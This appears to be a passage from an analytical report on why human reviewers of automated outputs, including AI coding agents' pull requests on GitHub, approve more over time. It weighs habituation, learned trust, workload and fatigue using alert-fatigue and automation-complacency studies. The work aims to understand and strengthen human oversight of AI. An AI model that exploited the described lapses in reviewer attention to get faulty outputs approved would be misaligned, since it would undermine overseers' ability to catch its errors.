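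The students' opinions are also evidence against learned trust. At the end, they rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.0 for the safe ones. Many had been installing apps with permissions that they said still worried them.

One weakness is that the changing prompts were also more striking, since half of the designs flashed, pulsed or otherwise moved. A comparison with an equally striking prompt that never changed would have separated the effect of novelty from that of prominence. But both groups began at 87%, so prominence made no apparent difference at first.

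Habituation can also spread from harmless messages to important ones. *The Fog of Warnings* describes two field experiments and a brain-imaging experiment in which habituation to ordinary notifications carried over to security warnings. The researchers could reduce the effect by making warnings look different or require a different response. They suggest it can occur even when people can consciously tell warnings from notifications. A learner who could tell them apart would estimate the risk of each separately.

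### What doctors say about clicking through

Wang and colleagues and Ancker and colleagues searched hospital and clinic records for signs of habit or desensitisation, but those records do not include what the doctors were thinking. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, asked 20 junior doctors in Australia about their experiences with alerts. One said that "you just click through them automatically", and another compared it to whack-a-mole. Some failed to notice alerts at all, which sounds more like habituation than habit.

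Some doctors said the pattern broke when their role changed or when it led them to make a mistake. One said they became complacent again after a while without further trouble. Both interruptions are consistent with either habit or learning. After a mistake, doctors have evidence that alerts matter, but a long run without another is evidence that they matter less. A new role changes both the cues around a doctor and which alerts are relevant.

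One doctor described how learning became a reflex: they read an alert the first time, decided it was not relevant to them, and kept dismissing it even though by the next day they had forgotten which drugs it mentioned. If this is common, asking whether a reviewer learned or formed a habit may be too simple, because a reviewer can keep acting out of habit on a judgement they made once and never revisited.

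The same doctor doubted that a new design would help for long, "regardless of whether it's in red or rainbow or purple". In the app-store experiment, changing designs helped for three weeks, but refusals still fell. Another doctor said having to give a reason for dismissing an alert at least made people skim it.

Many of the doctors thought they could recognise familiar alerts quickly and accurately, and they may be right. Interviews are poor evidence either way, because people cannot easily report what they have stopped noticing.

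### Whether habituation is a kind of learning

A warning that is nearly always false deserves less attention, as Herley argued about browser warnings. Habituation may be how people come to give such warnings less attention. If so, it would be a mistake to contrast reflex with learning.

Gershman offers a mathematical version of this idea. In his model, an animal receives noisy signals and estimates how intense their source really is. It responds according to the probability that the true intensity is above a danger threshold:

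response = Φ((estimated intensity − danger threshold) ÷ uncertainty)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. Suppose the estimate is one unit below the threshold. If the uncertainty is also one unit, the response is 16%. If repetition halves the uncertainty, the response falls to 2% because the animal is surer that it is safe, even though the estimated intensity has not changed.

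The model also produces the features that seemed to distinguish habituation from learning. The world may change during a pause, so uncertainty grows and the response recovers. Past experience is a poor guide to an unfamiliar stimulus, so the animal responds to it. A strong new stimulus raises the estimate for similar ones, which produces dishabituation.

Brain imaging does not settle the matter either. Vance and colleagues explain in their appendix that researchers disagree about whether the brain responds less to repeated images because nerve cells tire or because it comes to expect them. Recent work suggests that both happen.

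Gershman's argument makes it hard to dismiss habituation as irrational, but habituation can still be a bad way to review commands. The organism in his argument learns from the strength of the signal, while a reviewer needs to learn from whether the outputs were faulty. One of his examples is *Stentor*, a single-celled pond organism that contracts when touched and stops contracting after repeated mild disturbances. For *Stentor*, the gentleness of the touch is itself evidence of safety. An approval box looks the same whether the command inside is harmless or would delete a database, so its familiar look is no evidence that the command is safe.

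An experiment could separate the effect of repetition from the effect of evidence about reliability. Researchers would show everyone the same number of prompts at the same error rate and tell them after each decision whether the output was faulty. Some people would see one fixed design, and others would see a changing set of equally striking designs. If the detection rate fell further with the fixed design, evidence about reliability could not explain the difference. The app-store experiment came close to this, but it gave students no feedback.

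A second experiment would keep the design fixed but tell one group that some of the outputs they approved had caused damage, and the other that all of theirs had been fine. If people are learning how far to trust the system, the first group should inspect more than the second. If habituation is at work, inspection should still decline somewhat in both groups.

### From dismissing warnings to approving outputs

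Doctors who dismiss alerts and reviewers who approve outputs both click whatever removes the interruption and lets them continue working. In the app-store experiment, dismissal and approval were the same act, since students who ignored a warning were approving an app. Newton and colleagues also suggest that doctors, who now automatically dismiss less useful alerts, may automatically accept those from accurate AI systems.

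The findings apply best to short, frequent requests that always look alike, such as a coding assistant's permission prompts. Proposed code changes are longer and differ from one another, so reviewers have less opportunity to get used to them. Reviewers may still get used to what stays the same, such as the page layout, the agent's name and the standard wording of its summaries. The size of the effect may also differ, because students who install apps for course credit have less to lose than a programmer responsible for a product.

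### What a reflex predicts

If approval has become a reflex, the record should show the following even when the system's reliability and the reviewer's workload stay the same:

- Scrutiny falls as similar-looking requests accumulate, even if the reviewer never finds out whether the outputs were sound.
- It falls faster when the requests come close together.
- The detection rate falls for dangerous outputs as well as trivial ones, if the requests look alike.
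- Harmless requests reduce the attention that reviewers pay to important ones with the same design.
- After a break, a habituated reviewer inspects more for a while and then declines again, probably faster than before. A habit is more likely to survive the break.
- A new design restores some scrutiny even if it tells the reviewer nothing about the risk, but the effect weakens as the new design becomes familiar.
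- Moving the approval button or changing the reviewer's tools disrupts a habit, because it removes the cue for the click.
- Extra time for each review makes little difference unless something also draws the reviewer's attention back to the output.
- If the system gets worse but its requests look the same, the reviewer goes on approving at nearly the same rate until something forces them to notice.

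## How workload cuts inspection

In the workload account, how closely reviewers inspect outputs depends on how much they have to do now, including duties other than reviewing. Habituation depends instead on how many similar requests they have already seen. If people use a system more each month, both the current queue and the count of past requests grow, so either could explain a rising approval rate. Quiet days late in the record better distinguish the two explanations, because the queue is short but the count of past requests is high.

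### When the queue doubles

The reviewer from the earlier example spends 3 minutes on each output and catches 80% of the faults. In two hours a day, they can inspect 40 outputs. Suppose 80 outputs arrive each day and 20% of them, or 16, are faulty.

The reviewer could give every output half the time. How much they would miss depends on how quickly inspection finds faults. If each minute of reading finds the same share of the faults not yet found, then:

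detection rate = 1 − 0.2^(minutes ÷ 3)

At 90 seconds each, the reviewer catches 55% of the faults and misses about 7 of the 16. Inspecting 40 outputs properly and approving the other 40 unread would miss nearly 10, so skimming is better here. But if the first minute of a full three-minute inspection is spent working out what the output is for, and only the other two minutes find faults, skimming catches just 33% and misses nearly 11. An overloaded reviewer who skips half the queue may therefore be using the time well.

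With a false rejection rate of 5%, as before, the approval rate rises from 80% to 85% if the reviewer skims and to 90% if they skip some reviews. Review times would distinguish the two, because skimming shortens every review, while skipping leaves a cluster of almost instant approvals among reviews of normal length.

Working faster may do less harm in practice than in this example. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging*, a review for radiologists, cites an estimate that doubling the rate of examinations raises the risk of overlooking something by 25%. A radiologist who missed 20% of abnormalities at the original rate would miss 25% at double the rate, compared with 45% for the reviewer who skims.

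### Watching a machine while doing something else

The classic experiments on divided attention and automation are in Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). Forty people used a desktop flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to notice the ones it missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every 10 minutes.

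Automation with constant reliability made people inattentive only when they also had other tasks to do. In that case, after about 20 minutes, they were substantially worse at noticing the automation's failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people noticed failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied.

This is a problem for an explanation based purely on habituation, since people with only one task also looked at the same display repeatedly. It is less of a problem for learned reliability, because someone with nothing else to do loses almost nothing by looking at the display and should keep looking even if the automation rarely fails. Once people have other tasks, they should look less at automation whose reliability has stayed constant than at automation whose reliability keeps changing. People did roughly that, though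 Moray and Inagaki's objection to inferring complacency from missed faults applies here too. However, the constant group included people whose automation was consistently poor, and if learned reliability were the explanation, they should have learned to watch it closely.

In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also gave attention a central role in automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice instead of checking for oneself, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. If they are right, telling busy reviewers to be more careful is unlikely to help much unless their workload is also reduced.

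Someone monitoring a display can neglect it by looking elsewhere, but someone who must approve each output has to respond, so under pressure they are more likely to respond without reading.

### Testing overload against desensitisation

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations against each other in the same records, which covered three and a half years at a network of health centres in and around New York. The 112 clinicians (93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners) received 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. Clinicians typically accepted about a fifth of the reminders but less than 1% of the drug alerts. The reminders are the better test because acceptance of drug alerts had little room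 to fall.

If clinicians were overloaded, those with more work, more complex work or more uninformative alerts should have accepted fewer alerts. The researchers could not feasibly judge the usefulness of over a million alerts by hand, so they used repeats as a measure of uninformative alerts, counting those shown to the same clinician about the same patient in the same year. If clinicians became desensitised, they should have accepted a new reminder less often after its first months.

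| Measure | What it stands for | Acceptance of reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Patient visits per year | Amount of work | No detectable difference |
| Reminders per visit | Complexity of work | 30% lower for each additional reminder |
| Patients' other illnesses | Complexity of work | Lower, but not clearly so after adjustment |
| Share of reminders that were repeats | Uninformative alerts | 10% lower for each 5-point increase |
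| Time since a new reminder's launch | Desensitisation | No consistent decline |

The percentages are relative, so a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders at three per visit would be expected to accept 14% at four. The number of patients a clinician saw in a year made no detectable difference.

Ancker and colleagues concluded that the results were consistent with overload from complex work and uninformative alerts. They found no evidence of desensitisation or of an effect from workload in general, though neither of these negative results is strong. The design is still a good model for anyone with a log of approvals, because the data could have contradicted each explanation.

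The researchers measured workload per year and had no data on time pressure or interruptions. A part-time doctor with few visits in a year can still have frantic mornings. The relevant workload is the one a reviewer has when deciding, so an investigator should count the outputs waiting that hour or that day.

Only six new reminders had enough data for the desensitisation test. Acceptance of one peaked early and then fell, but it was a flu vaccination reminder, and patients who came late in the season may already have been vaccinated elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly declined. The clinicians were already receiving thousands of reminders a year. If they had become habituated to reminders in general, they might have ignored a new one from its first day, leaving no early peak. The researchers acknowledge that this exposure could have hidden both effects.

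### How much of the effect is overload

The finding about repeats may have another explanation, because ignoring reminders can produce repeats. Suppose two doctors each have a patient who is due for a test and visits four times in a year. One doctor orders the test at the first visit, and the reminder stops. The other ignores the reminder, so it appears at all four visits. The second doctor's record contains more reminders per visit and a larger share of repeats, although neither caused the low acceptance. In Ancker and colleagues' data, clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode 87.9% of its later appearances.

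Repeated reminders may also deserve less attention. A doctor who has already rejected a reminder for a good reason usually doesn't need to consider it again. Some of the apparent overload could therefore come from a higher share of repeats, even if the doctor reads each reminder as carefully as before.

By a rough calculation, the mix of first-time and repeated reminders probably can't explain the whole difference in acceptance. Repeats made up 16.5% of reminders for a clinician at the lower quartile and 35.1% for one at the upper quartile. If acceptance falls by 10% for every 5-point rise in that share, it should be about 32% lower for the second clinician. Suppose that clinicians always accept the same share of first-time reminders and never accept a repeat. First-time reminders fall from 83.5% to 64.9% of the total, so acceptance falls by 22%. Clinicians did accept some repeats, so the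 mix contributes less than that. But the statistical uncertainty is large, and the fall could be anywhere from 17% to 43% within the study's margin of error.

The remaining difference may also have a cause other than overload. Ancker and colleagues suggest that clinicians may be probability matching, which means acting on a signal about as often as doing so is useful. Clinicians who receive many useless repeats may learn that reminders in general are rarely worth reading, and so read first-time reminders less carefully too. They would be learning from the reminders' track record, though this could lead them to miss something important.

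The same problem affects studies that remove alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital that retired irrelevant drug alerts, after which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. The drop could reflect relief from overload, but it could also have happened without any change in how pharmacists treated the remaining alerts. If the hospital had removed half the alerts, and pharmacists had been overriding all of those, they would still have accepted 7 of every 100 original alerts, but now out of 50, which is an override rate of 86%. To show relief from overload, a researcher has to compare responses to the remaining alerts before and after the removal.

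Better evidence comes from studies in which somebody judges the individual decisions. Ancker and colleagues describe one about warnings of drug interactions with warfarin, a blood thinner, in which experts identified the inappropriate overrides. The only factor linked to these overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time. Trivial alerts don't make a serious one less serious, so this looks more like clinicians running out of attention than responding sensibly to useless information.

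Ray and colleagues suggest comparing override rates across types of alert. If the rates are similar, fatigue is more likely. If they differ a lot, people may be judging relevance, perhaps badly. An investigator could similarly compare approval rates for trivial and dangerous changes. This would not separate workload from habituation, though, since either could make someone treat all requests alike.

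### Present load and past exposure

Clinicians differ for reasons unrelated to workload. In Ancker and colleagues' study, nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as doctors to accept drug alerts. Comparing the same person's decisions under different workloads is therefore safer than comparing busy people with less busy ones.

*Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses* (Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues, 2022) came closer to this by analysing individual visits. The researchers studied an alert at a Californian health system that appeared when a patient's questionnaire indicated depression. It did not interrupt the doctor, who could respond by adding a diagnosis, opening further guidance or recording what had been done. The data covered 55,649 visits to 418 doctors over 41 months. For each visit, the researchers counted the other alerts competing for the doctor's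 attention and all the alerts the doctor had seen in the previous 90 days, excluding medication alerts.

Past exposure to alerts affected responses more than competing alerts in the same visit did. After adjusting for differences between doctors and patients, doctors responded to 39% of depression alerts when they had seen fewer than 125 alerts in the previous 90 days, and to 20% when they had seen more than 720. Competing alerts reduced responses only from 35% with none to 30% with three or more, and mattered mainly to doctors who had seen a moderate number of recent alerts. Perhaps doctors who had seen few could cope with some competition, while those who had seen the most already ignored so many that competing alerts made little difference.

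The timing also fits an effect that builds up. In June 2019, the average number of competing alerts per visit doubled from 0.6 to 1.2. Responses declined gradually over the following months, but they should have dropped at once if only the current load mattered.

This weakens Ancker and colleagues' case against desensitisation, but present workload may still matter. Doctors who see more patients also get more alerts, so a high 90-day count may partly reflect a busy quarter. Murad and colleagues did not adjust for the date, and anything else that changed as alerts accumulated could have contributed to the decline. The doctors were still reading at least some of the alerts, because they responded more often when the patient's depression score was higher.

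A decline over time is even weaker evidence when nobody has measured workload. *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (Embi and Leonard, 2012) followed 178 doctors who received alerts about patients who might be suitable for a clinical trial. Over 36 weeks, the share of alerts that doctors responded to fell from about 50% to 35%. Health Data Management's report on the study gives the decline as 2.7% every two weeks, and adds that referrals to the trial fell further, from about 33% of alerts to 9%. Ancker and colleagues cite the decline as 2.7% a week, but at that pace the response rate would have fallen to about 19%.

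Ancker and colleagues count this as support for desensitisation. But according to Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials*, the study covered 907 alerts, or about five per doctor. That is very little repetition over eight months, compared with the thousands of reminders clinicians in New York received each year. The doctors may have been habituated to alerts in general. They may also have had fewer suitable patients left to refer, which would help explain why referrals fell faster than responses.

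Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, found a different pattern at a hospital in Seoul. Over 18 months, 993 doctors received 2.7 million medication alerts, which appeared beneath the prescription as the doctor typed it and did not need a response. The researchers counted an alert as overridden if the doctor left the order unchanged, and by this measure doctors overrode 61.9% of the alerts. The override rate began to rise after about a year, and the average doctor's rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve.

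Habituation usually develops fastest at the beginning, so it doesn't explain well a rise in override rates that starts after a year. Workload explains it better, because the number of alerts also increased after the first year, and override rates rose more among doctors who received more alerts. But Cha and colleagues did not judge whether the overrides were appropriate. If the additional alerts were less relevant, even doctors who read every alert would have overridden more.

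### Tiredness within a shift

Tiredness and overload show up differently in a review record because a reviewer can be tired without having a long queue, or can start the morning with an unmanageable one.

In *The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work*, Dai, Milkman and colleagues studied whether health-care workers followed hand-hygiene rules. According to a 2015 summary by AHRQ PSNet, a US patient-safety site, compliance fell from about 43% in the first hour of work to 35% in the last hour of a 12-hour shift. The decline was larger in more intense shifts, so a heavy load seems to tire people as well as take up their time.

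Longer breaks between shifts helped only slightly. The Pharmaceutical Journal reports that an extra 12 hours off raised the odds of compliance by 1.3%, which would move a worker's compliance rate from 35% to about 35.3%. Washing hands is also much simpler than reviewing code, and a tired reviewer may lose accuracy while still following the procedure.

Night work can help separate the effects of tiredness and workload, because people may be more tired at night but have less to do. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* describes a hospital where junior radiologists wrote about 20 emergency reports an hour at night and 26 during the day. Colleagues corrected slightly fewer of the night reports, although the difference was not statistically significant. The paper suggests that the lighter load allowed more careful reading and the hospital's rest rules also helped. Juniors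 worked no more than 12 hours in a row and had 24 hours off before a night shift. This is suggestive, but mistakes are corrected only if somebody notices them, and whoever checks reports at night may be tired too.

An investigator can look for tiredness in a record of approvals by comparing outputs reviewed early and late in the same shift when the queue was equally long. A tired reviewer should be more careful again the next morning, while an overloaded one will be just as rushed if the queue is still there. Tiredness within a shift can't explain a rise in approvals over months unless shifts have become longer or more intense, reviewers are getting less rest, or more of the reviewing happens late in the day.

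Ray and colleagues point out that other demands on reviewers' attention can vary with the season or be unusually high during the baseline period. For example, if a team first measures its reviewers during a product launch, they may look more careful in later months because the launch is over.

### What overload predicts

If reviewers approve more because they have too much to do, the record should show the following even when the system's error rate and the appearance of its requests stay the same:

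- Scrutiny falls when the queue or the reviewer's other duties grow, and rises again when they shrink. The number of outputs reviewed in the past makes little difference once the investigator has allowed for present load.
- On a quiet day late in the record, a reviewer inspects about as carefully as on a quiet day near the start.
- New reviewers who face a full queue also inspect too little, although they have had no time to form a habit or learn the system's reliability.
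- The detection rate falls on busy days. If reviewers can recognise the riskiest outputs at a glance, they protect those and miss more faults elsewhere.
- More time or fewer outputs restores scrutiny fairly quickly, without a new design or any new evidence about the system.
- A new design with the same workload makes little difference unless it makes inspection faster.
- If a reviewer finds a fault and starts checking similar outputs more closely, other outputs get less attention or the queue gets longer.
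- If tiredness is the cause, scrutiny falls during each shift even when the queue stays the same length, and recovers after rest.

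## Checking that reviewers changed: the study of AI-written code on GitHub

A team's approval rate can rise without any reviewer changing. Suppose a strict reviewer approves 20% of outputs and a lenient one approves 50%. If they share the work equally, the team approves 35%. If the lenient reviewer later does 80% of the work, the team approves 44%, even though neither reviewer's own approval rate has changed.

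An investigator should therefore start by comparing each reviewer with themselves over time. They should also compare outputs of similar difficulty, separate the reviewer's experience from the date, look for a comparison group, and measure whether the outputs got better. *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu and colleagues' study of GitHub reviewers, is a good example to practise on because it includes some version of every step except the last. Yu and colleagues concluded that their results best fit "reflexive habituation under growing workload". They make a fairly good case that reviewers changed, but a much weaker one for the cause.

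### The same people, early and late

The reviews come from AIDev, a collection of pull requests by five coding agents. Li, Zhang and Hassan found the pull requests by searching GitHub for traces the agents leave, such as an account name or a standard prefix in a branch name (*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, 2025). A later version of the collection has detailed review records for 33,596 pull requests in 2,807 popular projects (Li, Zhang and Hassan, *AIDev*, 2026).

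Yu and colleagues selected the 400 people who had reviewed at least ten of the agents' pull requests. They made up 16% of the reviewers and wrote 11,429 reviews in about seven months, 68% of the total. The rise in the approval rate from 30.1% to 36.8% is between the first and second halves of each person's record. When the researchers divided the records into tenths by experience, the rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. About 52% of the 400 reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change.

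Because the same people are in both halves, a change in who was reviewing can't explain the rise. But people who disliked working with agents may have stopped before their tenth review, so the rise may not apply to reviewers in general.

The averages are also little use for judging any one reviewer. The median reviewer wrote 17 reviews, so a single approval changes the approval rate in half their record by about 12 percentage points. If that reviewer's chance of approving stayed at one in three, luck alone would give the difference between the two halves a standard deviation of about 23 points. The actual standard deviation across reviewers was 25 points. Most of the variation between reviewers could therefore be luck, and those who became less approving may not differ from the others. With 200 reviews in each half, luck would account for only about 5 points.

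### What counts as an approval

A review on GitHub can approve a change, request changes or only comment. Yu and colleagues divided approvals by all reviews, including those that only commented. Leaving out the comments gives the approval rate among decisive reviews:

| | First tenth of experience | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Only commented | 60.9% | 52.0% |
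| Approvals as a share of decisive reviews | 71% | 88% |

When reviewers made a decision, they went from refusing 29% of the time to 12%. That is a large change, and it is closer to what people usually mean by an approval rate. It is smaller between the two halves of the records, at roughly 77% to 85% if I average the tenths. (Yu and colleagues give 11.2% and 5.6% as the change-request rates for the halves too, but the tenths average about 8.9% and 6.7%.)

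A fall in requests for changes accounts for 5.6 points of the 14.5-point rise in approvals, and a fall in reviews that only commented accounts for the other 8.9. One pull request can receive several reviews. If a reviewer comments on every pull request a few times and then approves it, an approval rate of 27.9% means about 3.6 reviews per pull request, and 42.4% means about 2.4. The whole rise could therefore come from pull requests needing fewer rounds of review, without the reviewer approving any that they would once have refused.

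*Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026), which used a filtered sample of the same data, provides some evidence for this. GitHub Copilot's pull requests received an average of 4.94 reviews, compared with 1.39 for OpenAI Codex. The share of Copilot's pull requests that people merged stayed fairly stable over its 11 weeks in the data, while Yu and colleagues found that Copilot's repeat reviewers approved 9.1 points more often. Perhaps people were merging about the same share of Copilot's changes as before, but after fewer rounds of review. That could still be a problem if the missing rounds would have corrected faults.

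### Experience and date

If the agents improved during 2025, everyone should have approved more as the months passed. If the reviewers changed, approval should depend on how many reviews each person had done. Experience grows with time, so these explanations are hard to separate within a single reviewer's record.

Yu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of experience from that of the date with a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor affects the odds of approval. They fitted one for each of 343 reviewers, using the number of past reviews and the date. They left out the other 57 reviewers, who had approved either everything or nothing. The average coefficient was +0.11 for experience and −0.007 for the date. From this, they concluded that experience drove the rise in approval.

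The sizes of these coefficients are hard to compare. If the researchers counted experience in reviews and the date in days, without rescaling either, a coefficient of −0.007 per day would halve the odds of approval over 100 days. The signs are better evidence. The coefficient for experience was positive for 65% of reviewers, while the coefficient for the date was positive for 46%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

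A simpler check is to compare reviewers who started at different times. Suppose those who started in January approved 30% of their first ten outputs and were approving 42% by April. If reviewers who start in April also approve 30% at first, experience is the more likely cause of the rise. If they approve 42% from the start, the outputs or the project's standards have probably changed.

Even if experience does lead reviewers to approve more, the cause may not be trust or habit, because the reviewer may also be the person who instructs the agent. Raida and Hou (2026), in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, classified 78.9% of agents' pull requests as having one person who both reviewed the work and contributed code to it. With experience, someone in that position can learn to choose suitable tasks and describe them clearly, which improves the agent's code even if the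 agent never changes.

In its Economic Index report on learning curves, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier had a success rate about 4 percentage points higher than that of newer users, after adjusting for the task, model, country and type of use. This could mean that users learn to write better instructions, although Claude itself judged which conversations succeeded, and people who had poor results may have quit. If instructions do improve with practice, Yu and colleagues' regression would count the better code as a change in the reviewer.

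### Difficulty and the mix of agents

The agents' pull requests did not get smaller over time. Yu and colleagues found almost no correlation (+0.02) between the month and the median number of changed lines. But size is a crude measure of difficulty, since a ten-line change to a login system can be harder to check than 300 lines of documentation.

Controlling for the type of task would also help show whether reviewers changed. Pinna and colleagues found that people merged 82.1% of documentation changes but only 66.1% of new features. If 10% of an agent's work moved from features to documentation, its merge rate would rise by 1.6 points even if reviewers kept the same standards.

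The mix mostly shifted toward harder tasks. Features grew by 8.1 percentage points as a share of Copilot's pull requests and by 9.8 points for Devin, another agent. Yu and colleagues' reviewers dealt mainly with these two agents, so an easier mix of tasks probably doesn't explain the rise. Anyone with access to the data could check this directly by comparing early and late approvals within each type of task.

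The mix of agents is harder to dismiss. Devin's pull requests appear in the data from December 2024, but those of Copilot, Codex and Cursor appear only from May 2025. A monthly trend therefore begins mostly with Devin and ends with a mixture. The shift for each agent separately is safer evidence:

| Agent | Repeat reviewers | Change in approval rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 241 | +9.1 points | +5.8 to +12.3 |
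| Devin | 95 | +3.8 points | −0.8 to +8.3 |
| Codex | 51 | +1.8 points | −6.4 to +9.6 |
| Cursor | 18 | −1.4 points | −14.8 to +10.3 |

Only the rise for Copilot is clearly distinguishable from zero. Yu and colleagues also looked at people who reviewed code from several agents, and found average rises of 9 to 10 points for Copilot, Codex and Devin. They took this as a sign that the reviewers had changed, because an improvement in one agent would have raised approvals only for that agent. But the comparison includes only 75 reviewer-agent pairs, and Yu and colleagues call it underpowered. Several agents could also have improved at once.

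### Human-written code as a comparison

If reviewers were becoming more lenient in general, they should also have approved human-written code more often. Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' code 30.7% of the time and human code 37.8% of the time. By June, the rate for human code had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents' code was about 10 points higher.

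This is good evidence against general leniency. It is weaker evidence against the workload account, since a reviewer with a long queue should have less time for everyone's code, unless they save time mainly on the agents' changes. It does little to show whether reviewers learned to trust agents or approve their changes out of habit, because either could apply to agents alone.

About half of the divergence between January and June comes from the fall for human code, which needs its own explanation. Perhaps developers gave their easier tasks to agents and kept the difficult ones. Although 728 people reviewed both kinds of code, only 26 reviewed agents' code often enough in both periods to be compared individually. The monthly figures therefore mix changes in people's behaviour with changes in who was reviewing.

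Reviews of agents' code also differ in purpose, because people often use them to instruct an AI tool. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) classified the comments people left on pull requests in projects that had pull requests from both agents and humans. About 26% of the comments on agents' code were instructions to an AI tool, compared with 1.6% for human code. If reviewers needed to give agents fewer instructions over time, the approval rate per review would rise for agents but hardly at all for human authors.

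### Whether the code got better

Yu and colleagues had no data on defects. Merge rates can't substitute for defect data, because they depend on reviewers' standards as well as on the code. They also show no common upward trend. Pinna and colleagues found a steady rise only for Devin, and *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that merge rates went up and down over time.

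Other researchers have measured what happened to agents' code after people merged it. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, counted how often developers reverted a change within 90 days. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for later pull requests that corrected a fault in the original within 30 days. They matched pull requests automatically, by shared files and a "fix" label, and found a possible correction for 22.9% of agents' merged changes. When they checked these matches with human judges and an AI model, they confirmed a correction for only 4.5% of merged changes, so automatic matching alone would have overstated the rate about fivefold.

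| Author of the code | Reverted within 90 days | Verified fix within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Copilot | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% | 3.7% |

Reversions and verified fixes rank the agents differently. Codex had the fewest reversions, about half the human rate of 11.5%, but the most verified fixes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also found that agents' changes had 1.62 times the odds of needing a fix as human changes in the same projects. Developers may revert a change because they no longer want it, and may fix a valuable change instead of reverting it, so an investigator should use both measures if possible.

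Neither study divided its results by the reviewer's experience, so neither provides the comparison Yu and colleagues needed. They could compare how many of each person's early and late approvals went on to need a fix. In the earlier example of a reviewer whose approval rate rose from 80% to 87.5%, 5% of approved outputs were faulty at the start. That share would fall to 2.3% if the system improved, but rise to 11.4% if the reviewer began approving some outputs unread.

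A rise in faults among approved outputs would be especially strong evidence that reviewers had changed if the approval rate were also rising. If only the outputs had become worse, reviewers who worked as before would have approved fewer of them. Stable or falling faults would be harder to interpret, because better code could hide a decline in reviewers' care. Planting known errors in the code would help detect such a decline.

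To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the fix rate from 4.5% to 9%, this comparison would need about 480 approved changes from each period. Detecting an increase to 6% would take about 3,500 from each. The reviewers Yu and colleagues studied gave roughly 1,700 approvals in the first half and 2,100 in the second, which is probably enough to detect a doubling of the fix rate but not a modest increase. Every change also needs the same follow-up time, or the recent ones will look better than they are.

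When nobody has tracked faults, researchers can use the release dates of new models as a weaker check. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) suggests comparing agents' work before and after an upgrade. The code probably improved if approvals jump just after a release among both new and experienced reviewers.

### Fewer comments and longer waits

Yu and colleagues offered three interpretations of the rise. Reviewers may have calibrated their trust from good experience, a growing backlog may have led to slower reviews that ended in approval, or reviewers may have habituated. They favoured habituation mainly because reviewers' comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their experience to 0.79 in the last. Reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to reduce their comments most (correlation −0.556).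 Yu and colleagues argued that someone who had only calibrated their trust would approve more but inspect just as deeply.

But a rational reviewer would also inspect less, as the earlier benchmark showed. Yu and colleagues allow that some reduction may be rational but think this one is too large. They do not calculate how large a rational reduction would be, which would require knowing the error rate and how much harm a missed fault does.

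The correlation is also partly built in, because a reviewer who approves a change usually has less to comment on than one who wants it altered. If approvals never came with comments and other reviews always averaged the same number, those other reviews would need 1.40 comments each to produce the first tenth's average of 1.01 per review. In the last tenth, only 57.6% of reviews were not approvals, so the overall average would fall to 0.81. The change in mix would then explain almost the whole decline, without reviewers becoming less thorough in either kind of review. If approvals had 0.3 comments each, it would still explain about two-thirds.

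So the fall in comments is mostly the rise in approvals measured in another way. A better comparison would use reviews with the same outcome, for example by checking whether requests for changes had become less detailed. It would also separate criticism from instructions, since Duma and colleagues' figures suggest that a reviewer could leave fewer comments because the agent needs less direction. They counted general discussion comments, though, and the share that are instructions may differ for comments on lines of code.

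The other unusual result was that median latency, the time from the opening of a pull request to a review, rose from 3.9 hours in reviewers' early records to 13.5 hours in their later ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that changes waited longer in the queue and reviewers spent less time reading them. That is possible, but latency includes both waiting and reading, and nobody recorded either separately.

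Latency also depends on the agent. According to Li and colleagues' 2025 paper, Copilot opens a pull request before it has finished the work, and half its jobs take about 13 minutes. The median time until people accepted a change was 0.3 hours for Codex, 2.2 for Devin and 17.2 for Copilot. A reviewer who switched from Devin to Copilot in May would appear to slow down. A second or third review of the same change also has a longer latency than the first, even if the reviewer reads everything immediately.

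If backlog explained the approvals, reviewers should have approved more when latency was high. Yu and colleagues found a correlation of only +0.08 between the two, which was not statistically significant. This result doesn't support the backlog explanation, but it can't rule it out because latency is a poor measure of workload.

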